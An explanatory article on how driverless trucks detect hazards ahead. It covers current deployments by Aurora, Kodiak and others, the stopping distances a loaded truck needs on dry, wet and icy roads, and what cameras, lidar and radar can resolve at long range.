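# Whether self-driving trucks can reliably detect hazards ahead: sensor limits, rare situations and safety cases

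## What does a driverless truck consist of, and where do such trucks run?

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle that drives itself with nobody in the cab. Most are tractors in Class 8, the heaviest American weight class, and pull ordinary trailers between freight terminals. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a person to watch the road. Driverless trucks first carried paid freight on US highways in spring 2025, between Dallas and Houston, and the fleets are still small.

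A driverless truck is much like any other truck, apart from the added equipment. Aurora Innovation, the Pittsburgh company that opened the Dallas–Houston service, buys International LT tractors. Its supplier Roush installs Aurora's sensors and computers, along with backup systems for parts that could fail (Aurora, 2026). Remote assistance staff advise or authorise the truck but do not steer it. If a truck needs hands-on help, such as after a tyre blowout, Aurora sends somebody out, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

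Trucks reached this point later than robotaxis did. In *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, Fong (2026) attributes the delay partly to regulation, since trucks cross state lines and face different rules in each state, and partly to fear of what such a heavy vehicle does when something goes wrong at highway speed. Fong thinks better sensors have largely dealt with the fear, but whether they have depends on how early the truck detects a solid object in its path.

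### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the ODD

Many new vehicles can already brake and keep their lane, but a person must still watch the road at every moment. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts automation into numbered levels, and this kind of driver assistance ends at Level 2. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human driver is there to handle whatever it cannot. Driverless trucks are Level 4, which Fong describes as a system that drives within a limited area with no driver in the vehicle and calls for remote assistance when it needs to. Level 5 would mean driving anywhere with no remote help, and Fong finds that no one really expects it soon.

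If a driver-assistance system misses a stopped car, the person in the driver's seat should be watching the road and ready to brake. A truck with an empty cab has no such backup, and a remote assistant who cannot steer is no substitute for a driver in the last few seconds before a collision.

A Level 4 system drives only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the domain for its launch and the following months. It covers public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, by day and night, in dense traffic, through construction zones with cones and barriers, and in light to medium rain. The truck normally cruises at 65 mph. At launch it could drive without a person in sustained winds of up to 25 mph. Aurora had not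 designed the system for icy roads, so it did not send trucks out in those conditions. The software blocks any route outside the domain. If conditions worsen during a trip, the truck slows down or brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked off the road.

A published ODD can include conditions in which the trucks do not yet run driverless. Aurora's included night driving, but the law firm bulletin Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025) reports that driverless trips after dark began only at the end of July 2025, three months into the service. Driverless operation in rain took longer. According to StatementDog's *Aurora Innovation Inc (AUR) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025), an investor site's Chinese-language account of that summer's earnings call, Aurora promised to finish its validation for rain and strong wind by the end of the year.

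### From sensor reading to braking

A driverless truck uses cameras, radar and lidar to look for hazards, such as a car broken down in its lane a few hundred metres ahead. Cameras record visible light, which gives colour and fine detail in a flat image. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, and it works better than the other sensors in rain and fog. Lidar sends out laser light and measures distance by timing the reflection or comparing it with the light sent out, which builds up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Aurora's long-range lidar sends a continuous beam of changing frequency, a method called frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW), so it measures each point's speed towards or away from the sensor as well as its distance.

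Aurora says that this lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away, and that it does so nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar at highway speeds. At 65 mph a truck covers about 29 metres per second, so it takes roughly 15 seconds to travel 450 metres. Aurora's figures therefore imply that a conventional lidar would detect the same object at around 190 metres. The figures come from the manufacturer and refer to objects in general, not specifically to harder cases such as a dark car on a wet evening.

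Sensing is the first stage that can fail. A car beyond the crest of a hill or hidden behind another truck returns no signal to the sensors, and a dark car in heavy spray may return too little to be detected. Software later in the system cannot recover information that the sensors did not measure.

In the next step, detection, neural networks turn the pixels, echoes and laser points into a list of objects, each with a position, size and type. The car may be missing from this list even though the sensors picked it up, perhaps because it covers only a few pixels at that distance, or because it lies on its side and resembles nothing in the training data. One remedy is to have the software report solid objects without classifying them. Aurora has software that can do this and expects, without citing a test, that it would take a truck safely around a helicopter that had landed on the highway.

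Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next, and detection and tracking together make up most of what engineers mean by perception. For a stopped car, the system must establish that it is not moving. Cameras and conventional lidar measure position, so the software needs several readings in a row to work out a speed. Radar and FMCW lidar measure the closing speed directly. If the truck is travelling at 29 metres a second and the gap is shrinking at the same rate, the car is standing still. Each time the detector loses the car for a second, the truck travels another 29 metres, and enough of these gaps can mean that the system recognises the car too late.

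Perception software can also detect a real car and then ignore it. The software sometimes reports objects that aren't there, because of reflections, spray or a metal sign above the road. A truck that braked hard for every false object would endanger the traffic behind it, so developers set a confidence threshold below which the software ignores a detection. A real car can fall below that threshold. Lowering it would make the software miss fewer real obstacles, but the truck would brake for nothing more often.

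A truck can also wrongly dismiss a hazard by misjudging where it is. Aurora's trucks pass disabled vehicles on the shoulder every day, and a car on the shoulder requires much less of a response than a car in the lane. An American highway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, which at 400 metres spans roughly half a degree. To work out which lane the car is in, the system must combine its measurement with a detailed map and an estimate of the truck's own position, and an error of half a degree between them can make a car in the truck's lane appear to be on the shoulder.

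After tracking, the prediction stage estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The broken-down car will stay where it is, so predicting that it will soon pull away is another way of wrongly dismissing the hazard. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, either braking in the lane or moving over if the next lane is free. Aurora's planner combines behaviour learned from expert human drivers with fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light. Vehicle control turns the plan into steering and brake commands, and the result then depends on the truck's brakes, tyres and weight. Even with perfect perception, a truck can still hit the car because of a poor choice of manoeuvre or a brake fault, but neither is a failure to detect a hazard.

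In practice, these steps are not always separate. Some developers train a single network to perform several of them, which can make it hard to tell which step failed when the system doesn't account for a car.

### Who runs trucks with nobody in the cab

Companies call trucks "autonomous" whether or not a person is on board, so their mileage figures mean little until supervised and driverless miles are separated. On a supervised mile, the system drives while someone in the cab watches, ready to take over. If the system misses a stopped car, that person can brake, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do so. Aurora makes a separate safety argument for each kind of driving. Its argument for supervised driving relies on how it hires and trains the people in the cab and how easily they can take control, none of which applies when the cab is empty.

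Aurora (2025) announced on 1 May 2025 that it had begun regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston that week, after completing 1,200 miles without a driver. Safety observers, who ride in the cab while the truck drives itself, soon returned. Paccar, the parent of the truck makers Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked for them a couple of weeks after the launch, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Little has been published about Paccar's reason. According to StatementDog, Aurora told investors that its vehicles still contained some prototype parts. That would fit a manufacturer's caution about its own truck better than doubts about the driving software, but the link is an inference.

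Aurora continued to count these trips as driverless. Its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes new trucks that will allow driverless operations "without a partner-requested observer", which implies that driverless operations can also include one. The total was more than 20,000 miles at the end of July 2025. It passed 100,000 in early October, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had reached nearly 440,000. Aurora did not announce the trucks that need no observer until July 2026, so most of those miles must have been driven with somebody in the cab.

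Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported on 22 July that the new trucks, the International tractors, were starting on the Dallas–Houston route with no one behind the wheel, and that Aurora planned to use them across its whole network. That network had grown to 10 routes across the southern states. Fort Worth to El Paso opened in October 2025, and Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) describes the later extension to Arizona. Aurora has cleared all these routes for driverless service by its own definition of "driverless", but in July Dallas–Houston was the only one where sources reported trucks with nobody behind the wheel.

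The number of such trucks was small too. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts on the call covered by Transport Topics that the company had 25 trucks running at the end of July, of which "a handful" were Internationals. A day before the call, Paccar had said it did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, so the trucks running with empty cabs were probably just the Internationals. Aurora expected to have 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September and about 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. It also still runs supervised trucks when it is learning something new. In the spring of 2026, it had just begun supervised tests of weigh stations and of refuelling at truck stops.

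Kodiak AI, a developer from Mountain View, California, began running trucks with no one aboard before Aurora did, though not on highways. Its trucks have run this way since December 2024 for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, the oil region of west Texas and New Mexico, and Atlas owned 35 trucks with Kodiak's system by the end of June 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). For its first driverless highway service, Kodiak has chosen the same 219-mile Dallas–Houston route that Aurora uses. In late September an observer was still riding along, and Kodiak planned to remove that person by the end of 2026. Kodiak said its trucks were completing the run, including city streets, without the observer taking control.

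Kodiak has driven more than 3.5 million miles on that lane since 2019, all of them supervised, which is about eight times Aurora's driverless total. Guthrie (2026), in *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*, reported the start of Kodiak's other Texas highway service in October 2026. Those trucks have a safety driver on board for now, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas.

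Volvo's trucks also have safety drivers on board. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a unit of the Swedish truck maker, offers a factory-built tractor that uses Aurora's system, and Aurora (2026) named the logistics company DSV and the audiovisual firm AVI-SPL as new customers for it. Carrier Atlas' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions drops safety drivers Q1 2027 in Texas* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the date for removing the safety drivers, and a target of more than 300 trucks by the end of that year. Volvo also works with a second developer, Waabi. Their trucks began hauling freight for a customer, Warp, between Dallas and Houston in October 2026, as WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026) reported. WBAP calls these runs "autonomous", but given Volvo's 2027 date there is very likely somebody in the cab.

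The public figures for other companies often don't show how many trucks run without a person. The Swedish firm Einride, for example, had contracts worth $167 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2026, up from $95 million at the end of June, according to Einride (2026). Torc (owned by Daimler Truck), the Houston start-up Bot Auto and several Chinese companies are also developing self-driving trucks, and some of these companies may be running trucks with empty cabs.

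## How far ahead must a loaded truck detect a hazard?

A loaded truck travelling at 65 mph on a dry, level road needs about 150 metres to stop for a stationary object, counting from the moment its sensors first pick the object up. On ice it can need three times as much. The truck travels at full speed while the system recognises the hazard and the brakes come on, and then it slows to a halt:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

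Here v is the truck's speed, t is the delay before full braking and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the truck travels during the delay, and the second is the braking distance, s. To stop a truck of mass m, the brakes must absorb its kinetic energy, ½mv². They do this by exerting a force m·a over the distance s, so m·a·s = ½mv² and s = v²/(2a). Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

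### The delay before full braking

The worked examples here assume a delay of 1.5 seconds, which is a plausible round figure, not a measurement of any company's truck. At 65 mph (29.1 metres per second), a truck covers 44 metres in that time.

Detection and confirmation probably take up most of a self-driving truck's reaction time. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research truck whose lidars scan ten times a second. At 65 mph, a truck moves 2.9 metres between scans. If the software waits for ten consistent scans before it trusts a faint, distant object, confirmation takes a full second. Accepting the object after three scans would save about 20 metres but cause more false alarms. Running the neural networks and choosing a manoeuvre might take another 0.2 seconds.

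The brakes add their own lag, because compressed air takes time to fill the chambers at each wheel. The US truck braking standard, FMVSS 121, requires the chambers to reach 60 psi within 0.45 seconds on a truck and 0.60 seconds on most trailers, according to Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 121, Revision 5* (2025), which reproduces the American text. The truck is already slowing while the pressure builds, so it doesn't travel at full speed for that whole time. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a formula that treats the build-up roughly as if half of it passed at full speed. A lag of 0.45 seconds then adds about 6.5 metres at 65 mph, and 0.60 seconds adds nearly 9. Allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes brings the total to 1.5 seconds.

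### Worked distances

If a loaded truck decelerates at 4 m/s² on a dry road, then at 65 mph it travels 43.6 metres during the delay before braking and 105.5 metres while braking, a total of 149 metres. The table gives the same calculation for wet and icy roads, and for 75 mph, the highest speed limit in Aurora's published operating domain.

| Surface | Assumed deceleration | 65 mph, level | 75 mph, level | 65 mph, 6% downgrade | 75 mph, 6% downgrade |
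|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 m/s² | 149 m | 191 m | 167 m | 215 m |
| Wet | 2.5 m/s² | 212 m | 275 m | 264 m | 344 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 466 m | 612 m | about 1,070 m | about 1,410 m |

On a 6% downgrade, gravity reduces the truck's deceleration by 0.59 m/s². This loss is modest on a dry road, but on ice it is more than half of the available deceleration, and the stopping distance exceeds a kilometre. On level ice, slowing from 65 to 45 mph halves the stopping distance to about 233 metres.

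Aurora claims a 450-metre range for its lidar, which would be enough for every dry and wet case in the table. Its comparison implies that conventional lidar reaches about 190 metres, which would be enough on a dry, level road at 65 mph but not on a wet one.

These figures are for a stationary hazard. For a vehicle moving steadily in the same direction, the difference in speed replaces v, so a truck doing 65 mph behind a tractor doing 30 needs only about 54 metres to avoid hitting it. A car coming the wrong way must be detected from much farther away. In the 8.8 seconds the truck takes to stop on a dry road, a car approaching at 65 mph covers 255 metres, so the system would have to detect it about 400 metres away for the truck to be stationary when the car arrived.

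### Do real trucks brake this well?

A deceleration of 4 m/s² is pessimistic for a truck in good order on a dry road. FMVSS 121 requires most loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres), and the heaviest within 310 feet (94 metres). Under NHTSA's formula, those limits correspond to steady decelerations of about 5.1 and 4.1 m/s².

The official test, however, uses a very grippy surface and a trailer with no brakes, and the tractor has to meet the limit in only one of six stops. When NHTSA introduced the 250-foot limit in its 2009 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, it acknowledged that the test isolates the tractor's brakes and does not directly reflect how a whole tractor-trailer stops on the road.

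*Effects of Tire Rolling Resistance On Class 8 Tractor-Trailer Stopping Distance* (Lascurain, 2015) measured stopping distances for the whole vehicle. At 80,000 pounds, with working trailer brakes, the truck stopped from 60 mph in an average of 224 to 227 feet (68 to 69 metres) on dry concrete, depending on the tyres. In a sample run, it decelerated at about 6 m/s² once the brakes were fully applied. Increasing the weight from 60,000 to 80,000 pounds lengthened the stopping distance by only about eight feet on average.

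If the brakes are strong enough, a truck's mass cancels out of the equation, because a heavier truck carries more energy but also presses its tyres harder onto the road, which gives them more grip. Trucks stop more slowly than cars because of their brakes and tyres, though people usually blame their weight. A modern car stops from 60 mph on a dry road in roughly 40 metres.

Brake wear is the best reason to assume a deceleration of only 4 m/s². *Analysis of Variability in Heavy Truck Braking Systems* (Lascurain, 2021) reports an average stop of 229 feet in official tests of 105 tractors, with 95% expected to fall between 203 and 255. Those tractors had new, carefully run-in brakes. An NHTSA research tractor that had once stopped in 249 feet needed about 295 when it was prepared for more tests, an average of 4.0 m/s². Truck makers also told NHTSA that 45% of trucks in crashes where the driver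 relied mainly on braking had brakes that broke the rules. The makers were arguing against the strictest version of the new limit at the time, so they had an interest in pointing to poor maintenance. Even so, a fleet that runs its trucks for hundreds of thousands of miles can't assume the brakes will stay as they were on the test track.

The wet figure of 2.5 m/s² is harder to defend as a typical value. On wet concrete, Lascurain's fully loaded truck had average stopping distances of 256 to 273 feet, which means it slowed at an average of at least 4.3 m/s². Scaling the longest average up to 65 mph and adding 1.2 seconds of travel for detection and computing gives about 133 metres, far below the 212 in the table. The 2.5 m/s² figure is better read as an allowance for worn tyres, standing water or polished asphalt, which a skid-pad test doesn't cover.

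For ice, the assumption is about right and may even be optimistic. Nokian Heavy Tyres' *SafeTrucks White Paper* (2026) reports stops from about 80 km/h on a slippery winter surface. A car needed 110 metres and a 40-tonne semi-trailer combination needed 203, so the truck decelerated at only about 1.2 m/s². Nokian sells truck tyres, but the Finnish Meteorological Institute describes measurements from satellite and inertial sensors on each vehicle, backed up by hand measurements. Grip is even lower on smooth ice. Hjort (2019) notes in *The snow grip of heavy vehicle drive axle winter tyres* that winter tyres barely improve a truck's grip on really slippery ice. Studs can add 30%, but the truck still has less grip than a car on ordinary summer tyres.

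Brakes also lose force when they get hot on long descents. In the FMVSS 121 bench test for this, each brake must make ten hard slowdowns from 50 to 15 mph, 72 seconds apart, and a minute later still reach a deceleration of 4.27 m/s² from 20 mph. A driverless truck that has been braking down a mountain for longer than the test lasts may decelerate less than its planning software predicts.

### Why an emergency stop is not enough

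Ghilotti and colleagues, at Torc and Princeton University, write that a fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h (about 75 mph) needs "over 150–200 m" to stop. This roughly agrees with the 189 metres the formula gives for a dry road. However, they do not separate the delay from the braking. If their range covers braking alone, it implies a deceleration of 2.8 to 3.7 m/s², and the full stopping distance would be 200 to 250 metres.

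They also translate the range into 4.5 to 6 seconds of "look-ahead", the time the truck would take to cover that distance without slowing. A system that detects hazards at 80 metres has 2.4 seconds, and they argue that sensing and planning use up all of it. That looks overstated if the delay is 1.5 seconds, but the truck would still have only 30 metres left for braking and would hit the obstacle at about 106 km/h.

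A truck must see farther ahead for ordinary driving than for an emergency stop. *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (Palladin, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) calls for at least 250 metres at speeds above 100 km/h. A dry emergency stop from 100 km/h takes 138 metres, which leaves about four seconds for planning. Both papers share many of the same researchers and present tools for long-range perception, which gives those researchers a reason to stress the need for it, but the arithmetic supports them. A truck that slows for a queue at a gentle 1.5 m/s², so that the traffic behind can react and the cargo doesn't shift, needs 325 metres at 65 mph. Changing lanes also takes time, because the truck may have to wait for a gap long enough for itself and its trailer.

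### Steering around the hazard

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. A truck that accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² for half of the manoeuvre, then decelerates sideways at the same rate, takes 2.7 seconds to move over one lane (3.7 metres). With the same 1.5-second delay, it travels 123 metres at 65 mph, compared with 149 metres to stop on a dry road. At 75 mph, the distances are 141 and 191 metres. The calculated difference is larger on a slippery road.

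A truck that swerves to avoid a hazard can roll over or lose control of its trailer. A loaded tractor-trailer typically starts to tip at a sideways acceleration of around 3 to 4 m/s², or less if the cargo sits high or is liquid, whereas a car would normally slide before it rolled. Braking also leaves the tyres less grip for turning. If the tractor's rear wheels lose their sideways grip, the trailer can push the tractor round until the two fold together (jackknifing). If the trailer's wheels lose it instead, the trailer swings out into the next lane. A fatal crash of that kind led to the experiments in *Full-Scale Testing and Analysis of Tractor-Trailer Braking Performance* (2010), which combined full braking from 65 to 70 mph with a lane change.

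Antilock brakes reduce the danger, but FMVSS 121 tests braking in a curve only at 30 mph or less. The tractor must stay inside a 12-foot lane on a wet bend in three stops out of four, and its sideways acceleration at 30 mph is only about 1.2 m/s². *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent crashes in which trucks lost control on wet or icy roads, including one that jackknifed inside a Wyoming tunnel in 2025. Even on a dry road, a truck can swerve safely only if the neighbouring lane is empty, so the system must already know what is beside and behind the truck when it detects the obstacle. Swerving is therefore a poor fallback for inadequate forward sensors.

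### How far ahead do human drivers see?

In experiments, alert drivers faced with an unexpected obstacle generally take one to two seconds to get a foot on the brake. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds, to cover slower drivers and less obvious hazards. With a 2.5-second reaction time, stopping from 65 mph on a dry road takes 178 metres. An automated system with a 1.5-second delay saves about 30 metres compared with a driver who takes 2.5 seconds, but very little compared with a quick driver.

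The bigger difference is that people don't always look. Lu and colleagues attribute 31 of 53 serious North American truck crashes to the truck's driver, and in some of them a tired or distracted driver ran into slow or stationary traffic. They chose the crashes from investigation reports and news stories, so the share may not hold for truck crashes in general. Average reaction times from experiments with alert volunteers leave out drivers who never brake.

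By day, on a straight road, a driver can see a stopped car from much further away than the truck needs to stop. At night, tail lights and reflectors are visible from several hundred metres, but dipped headlights point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming traffic, and drivers using them often fail to notice a pedestrian in dark clothes until well within 100 metres. If a driver doing 65 mph notices the pedestrian at 60 metres, then even if the truck reaches full braking in 1.5 seconds, only 16 metres remain and it hits the person at about 60 mph. To stop in time, the truck would have to be doing no more than 37 mph, or 51 mph if the driver noticed the pedestrian at 100 metres.

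Truck drivers routinely go faster than that on dark highways, usually without crashing, because there is almost never an unlit object in the lane. A driverless truck could therefore match human drivers at night and still be unable to stop for a dark tyre or a person on the road. To do better, it has to detect unlit objects at 150 metres or more, where they send very little light back.

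## What can cameras, radar and lidar resolve at that distance?

In clear air at 250 metres, a good camera puts about 30 pixels across a stopped car. A lidar may cross the car with only one to three lines of laser points, and a radar may merge the car with the guardrail beside it. A 30-centimetre piece of tyre is much harder for all three to resolve.

### Cameras

A camera spreads its pixels over its whole field of view, so each pixel covers more of the road the farther away the road is. At distance R, one pixel covers a width of roughly

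w = R·φ/N

Here φ is the field of view in radians and N is the number of pixels across it. Each camera on the research truck that Ghilotti and colleagues describe has 3,848 pixels across 52.8° (0.92 radians). At 250 metres each pixel covers about 6 cm, so a 30 cm tyre fragment spans about five pixels.

The software rarely works with all five pixels. Ghilotti and colleagues had to shrink the images threefold to keep the computing manageable, which left fewer than two pixels across the fragment and about ten across the car. A longer lens with a quarter of the field of view would put 20 pixels across the fragment on the same chip, but it would cover only 13° of the scene, so the truck would need more cameras and more computing to watch the rest.

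A single camera measures direction but not distance. Two cameras side by side can triangulate distance because an object appears at slightly different places in their images. On the research truck, the forward pair is about 1.57 metres apart. With the lens described above, an object 250 metres away would shift by about 24 pixels between the images, and an error of one pixel would change the estimated distance by about 10 metres. This error grows with the square of the distance. In Ghilotti and colleagues' tests, at distances of 150 to 250 metres, the stereo methods were wrong by 20 to 21 metres on average and the best single-camera method by nearly 28. Errors that large make it hard to tell from one second to the next whether the car ahead is stationary or just slow.

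Glare can ruin even a high-resolution image. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record at once. Automotive cameras commonly extend it to around a million to one by combining several exposures, which helps at a tunnel exit or in the shadow of an overpass. A low sun is harder to deal with because some of its light scatters inside the lens and lands on the same pixels as the car ahead, and changing the exposure can't remove it. Aurora's trucks combine high-dynamic-range cameras with lidar to hold their lane in glare, according to Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026).

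### Lidar

A lidar brings its own light, but very little of it comes back. For an object wider than the beam, the returning share is roughly

P_r/P_t = ρA/(πR²)

where P_t is the power sent out, P_r the power received, ρ the object's reflectivity, A the area of the receiving lens and R the distance. Take a lens 5 cm across and a surface that reflects 10% of the light. From 250 metres, about one billionth of the light returns, before any losses in the optics or the air. If the object is smaller than the beam, some of the light misses it and the return is weaker still.

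By the same formula, maximum range grows with the square root of reflectivity. White paint reflects about 80% of the light. A tyre may reflect 5% or less, because its rubber contains carbon black, which absorbs infrared as well as visible light. A lidar can therefore detect a white van at about four times the distance at which it can detect a tyre. A black car is easier to detect than its paint alone would suggest, because its number plate and rear reflectors send light straight back towards the source.

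Luminar's founder, Austin Russell, told Fortune (2017) that the best rival lidars detected dark objects only up to 35 metres away, while Luminar's detected them up to 200 metres away. Much of the difference came from wavelength. Lidars then usually used light at 905 nanometres, which passes through the eye and focuses on the retina, so safety rules keep its power low. At around 1,550 nanometres, water in the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina. This allowed Luminar to send out 40 times the power of its rivals, according to IEEE Spectrum's *22-Year-Old Lidar Whiz Claims Breakthrough*. Forty times the power gives 6.3 times the range, which would increase 35 metres to about 220. Russell had a commercial interest in the comparison, but his figures are consistent with this calculation.

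Aurora's long-range lidar, FirstLight, also works at around 1,550 nanometres, according to LEDinside's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Aurora Releases LiDAR Sensor for Its Self-driving Cars*. The drawback is cost, because ordinary silicon detectors don't respond to that wavelength.

More power doesn't help if the beams pass on either side of the object. Beams 0.1° apart are 35 cm apart at 200 metres, so a 30 cm tyre fragment can sit between them. The long-range lidar on Ghilotti and colleagues' truck, made by Aeva, has about 100 lines over 30°. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 0.3° apart, or 1.3 metres at 250 metres, and a line would cross a fragment 30 cm high in about one scan out of four. At 400 metres, the limit of this lidar's range, the lines would be 2.1 metres apart, so a car could fit between them.

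Makers can reduce the problem by packing lines more densely near the horizon, and the truck's pitching moves the lines from scan to scan. Line counts are also rising. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-written article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), China's car industry has called 2026 the first year of the thousand-line lidar. The article names new models from Huawei, Hesai and RoboSense. A thousand lines over 30° would be 13 cm apart at 250 metres, close enough to put two lines on the tyre fragment if enough light came back from the rubber.

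### How FMCW lidar measures speed

An FMCW lidar sweeps its laser's frequency steadily up and then down, and mixes the returning light with the light it is sending out at that moment. Light takes 3 microseconds to travel to an object 450 metres away and back. If the frequency changes by 100 megahertz every microsecond, the returning and outgoing light differ by 300 megahertz, and the lidar calculates the distance from that difference.

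Motion adds a Doppler shift. If the gap is closing at speed v, the returning light's frequency rises by

f_D = 2v/λ

where λ is the wavelength. At 65 mph and 1,550 nanometres, the shift is about 38 megahertz. The difference between outgoing and returning light shrinks to 262 megahertz on the upward sweep and grows to 338 on the downward one. The average of the two (300) gives the distance, and half the gap between them (38) gives the speed. FirstLight does this for every point it measures, as the Aurora engineers Benko, Kadlec and colleagues (2021), in *FMCW lidar for autonomous vehicles*, describe. Mixing also brings out faint returns and rejects light that doesn't match the outgoing beam, such as sunlight or another vehicle's lidar.

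Getting the speed from the first scan could save a good part of a second when a vehicle far ahead is braking hard. It helps less with debris, because a tyre lying in the lane approaches the truck at practically the same speed as the road and barriers around it. To detect the tyre, the lidar still needs enough points on it to show that something is sticking up. The lidar also measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road far ahead looks nearly stationary in the speed data.

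FMCW measurements also take longer than pulsed ones. With an upward and a downward sweep of 10 microseconds each, one FMCW beam can measure 50,000 points a second. A pulsed beam that waits only for the light to return from 450 metres could measure over 300,000. Makers compensate by running several FMCW beams in parallel.

### Radar

Radar echoes weaken much faster with distance than lidar returns do. The standard radar equation is

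P_r = P_t·G²·λ²·σ / ((4π)³·R⁴)

G is the antenna's gain, a measure of how tightly it focuses the waves, and σ is the object's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly it reflects them. A lidar beam is narrow enough for most of it to land on a car. A radar beam spreads out on the way to the object, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Each leg contributes a factor of R², so doubling the distance reduces the echo to a sixteenth of its strength.

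A radar's detection range grows only with the fourth root of an object's radar cross-section, so an object with a hundredth of a car's cross-section is still detectable at about a third of the distance. If a radar can detect a car with a cross-section of 10 square metres at 300 metres, it can detect debris with a cross-section of 0.1 square metres at 95 metres, which is less than a truck doing 65 mph needs to stop on a dry road.

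Working out the direction an echo came from is harder. The finest angle an antenna can resolve, in radians, is roughly the signal's wavelength divided by the antenna's width. Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so an antenna 20 cm wide resolves about 1.1°. At 250 metres, that angle spans 4.9 metres, more than the width of a lane. The radar can locate a lone object more precisely than this, but two objects closer together than that blur into one if they are at the same distance and speed.

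In moving traffic, radar can avoid much of the problem by using differences in speed, because it can easily tell a car doing 60 mph from one doing 55 in the next lane. But a stopped car approaches the truck at the same speed as guardrails, overhead signs, bridges and manhole covers, and a metal object that the truck can safely pass under or over may return a strong echo. For this reason, early adaptive cruise control systems often ignored stationary echoes and relied on the driver to brake, which a driverless truck can't do.

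Aurora uses imaging radar, which is meant to solve this by resolving the direction of an echo both horizontally and vertically. But height is hard to resolve at long range. The underside of a bridge might be 4 metres above the middle of a stopped car, which at 250 metres is an angle of only 0.9°. An antenna 10 cm tall can only separate objects at least 2.2° apart, so it couldn't distinguish the car from the bridge until the truck was about 100 metres away. That is too late to stop from 65 mph, so the radar needs either a taller antenna or help from the other sensors.

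### What does a range of 450 metres mean?

Aurora's claim of a nine-second advantage implies that conventional lidar has a range of around 190 metres, and Aurora uses 200 metres in a comparison on its website. The claim holds only for a stationary object. For a car approaching at the same speed as the truck, the advantage would be half as long.

FirstLight's range advantage also depends on which lidars count as conventional. *NVIDIA stworzyła mózg samochodu przyszłości. Jego nowe oczy widzą na kilometr* (Łysoń, 2026) reports on Apollo, a lidar from the American maker AEye with a claimed range of one kilometre. FirstLight's first generation has no range advantage over a lidar like that.

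The bigger problem is that the 450-metre figure is given without the target's reflectivity. Lidar makers often quote a range for a surface that reflects 10% of the light, and some quote a longer range for a bright surface. The table applies the square-root rule to both possibilities, assuming that the object fills the beam.

| Quoted range | Reflectivity of the test surface | Range for a 10% surface | Range for a 5% surface |
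|---|---|---|---|
| 450 m | 80% | 159 m | 113 m |
| 450 m | 10% | 450 m | 318 m |
| 1,000 m | 80% | 354 m | 250 m |
| 1,000 m | 10% | 1,000 m | 707 m |

A truck needs about 149 metres to stop from 65 mph on a dry road. Aurora's FirstLight lidar would detect a tyre too late if Aurora measured its 450-metre range on a bright surface, but with distance to spare if the surface was dark.

Aurora has claimed to track vehicles more than 400 metres away, and a video on its website, *Detecting a pedestrian at night*, shows a person on the shoulder at over 300 metres. When it introduced its FirstLight lidar, Aurora (2020) claimed a range of more than 300 metres even for dark objects, as LEDinside reported. If "dark" meant reflecting 10% of light, the same lidar would reach 450 metres on a surface reflecting about 22%, a plausible average for traffic, and about 210 metres on a tyre. That would be enough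 for a dry road even at 75 mph. However, this estimate relies on marketing figures for an early version of the sensor and ignores the gaps between beams.

The 2026 hardware has a longer claimed range, but what it can resolve at that distance is still unclear. Aurora's next FirstLight reaches 1,000 metres and gives "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon", according to *Autonomous Trucking*, a set of slides that Aurora's Ezzy (2026) presented to California's transportation commission. The 34 seconds are again the range divided by 65 mph. Dnistran, in *Aurora's New Autonomous Truck Hardware Is Designed To Last One Million Miles*, puts the range at half a mile (about 800 metres) in direct sunlight or at night. Neither source specifies what object can be detected at the stated range. Small objects are also hard to detect at a kilometre, since beams 0.1° apart would be 1.7 metres apart at that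 distance.

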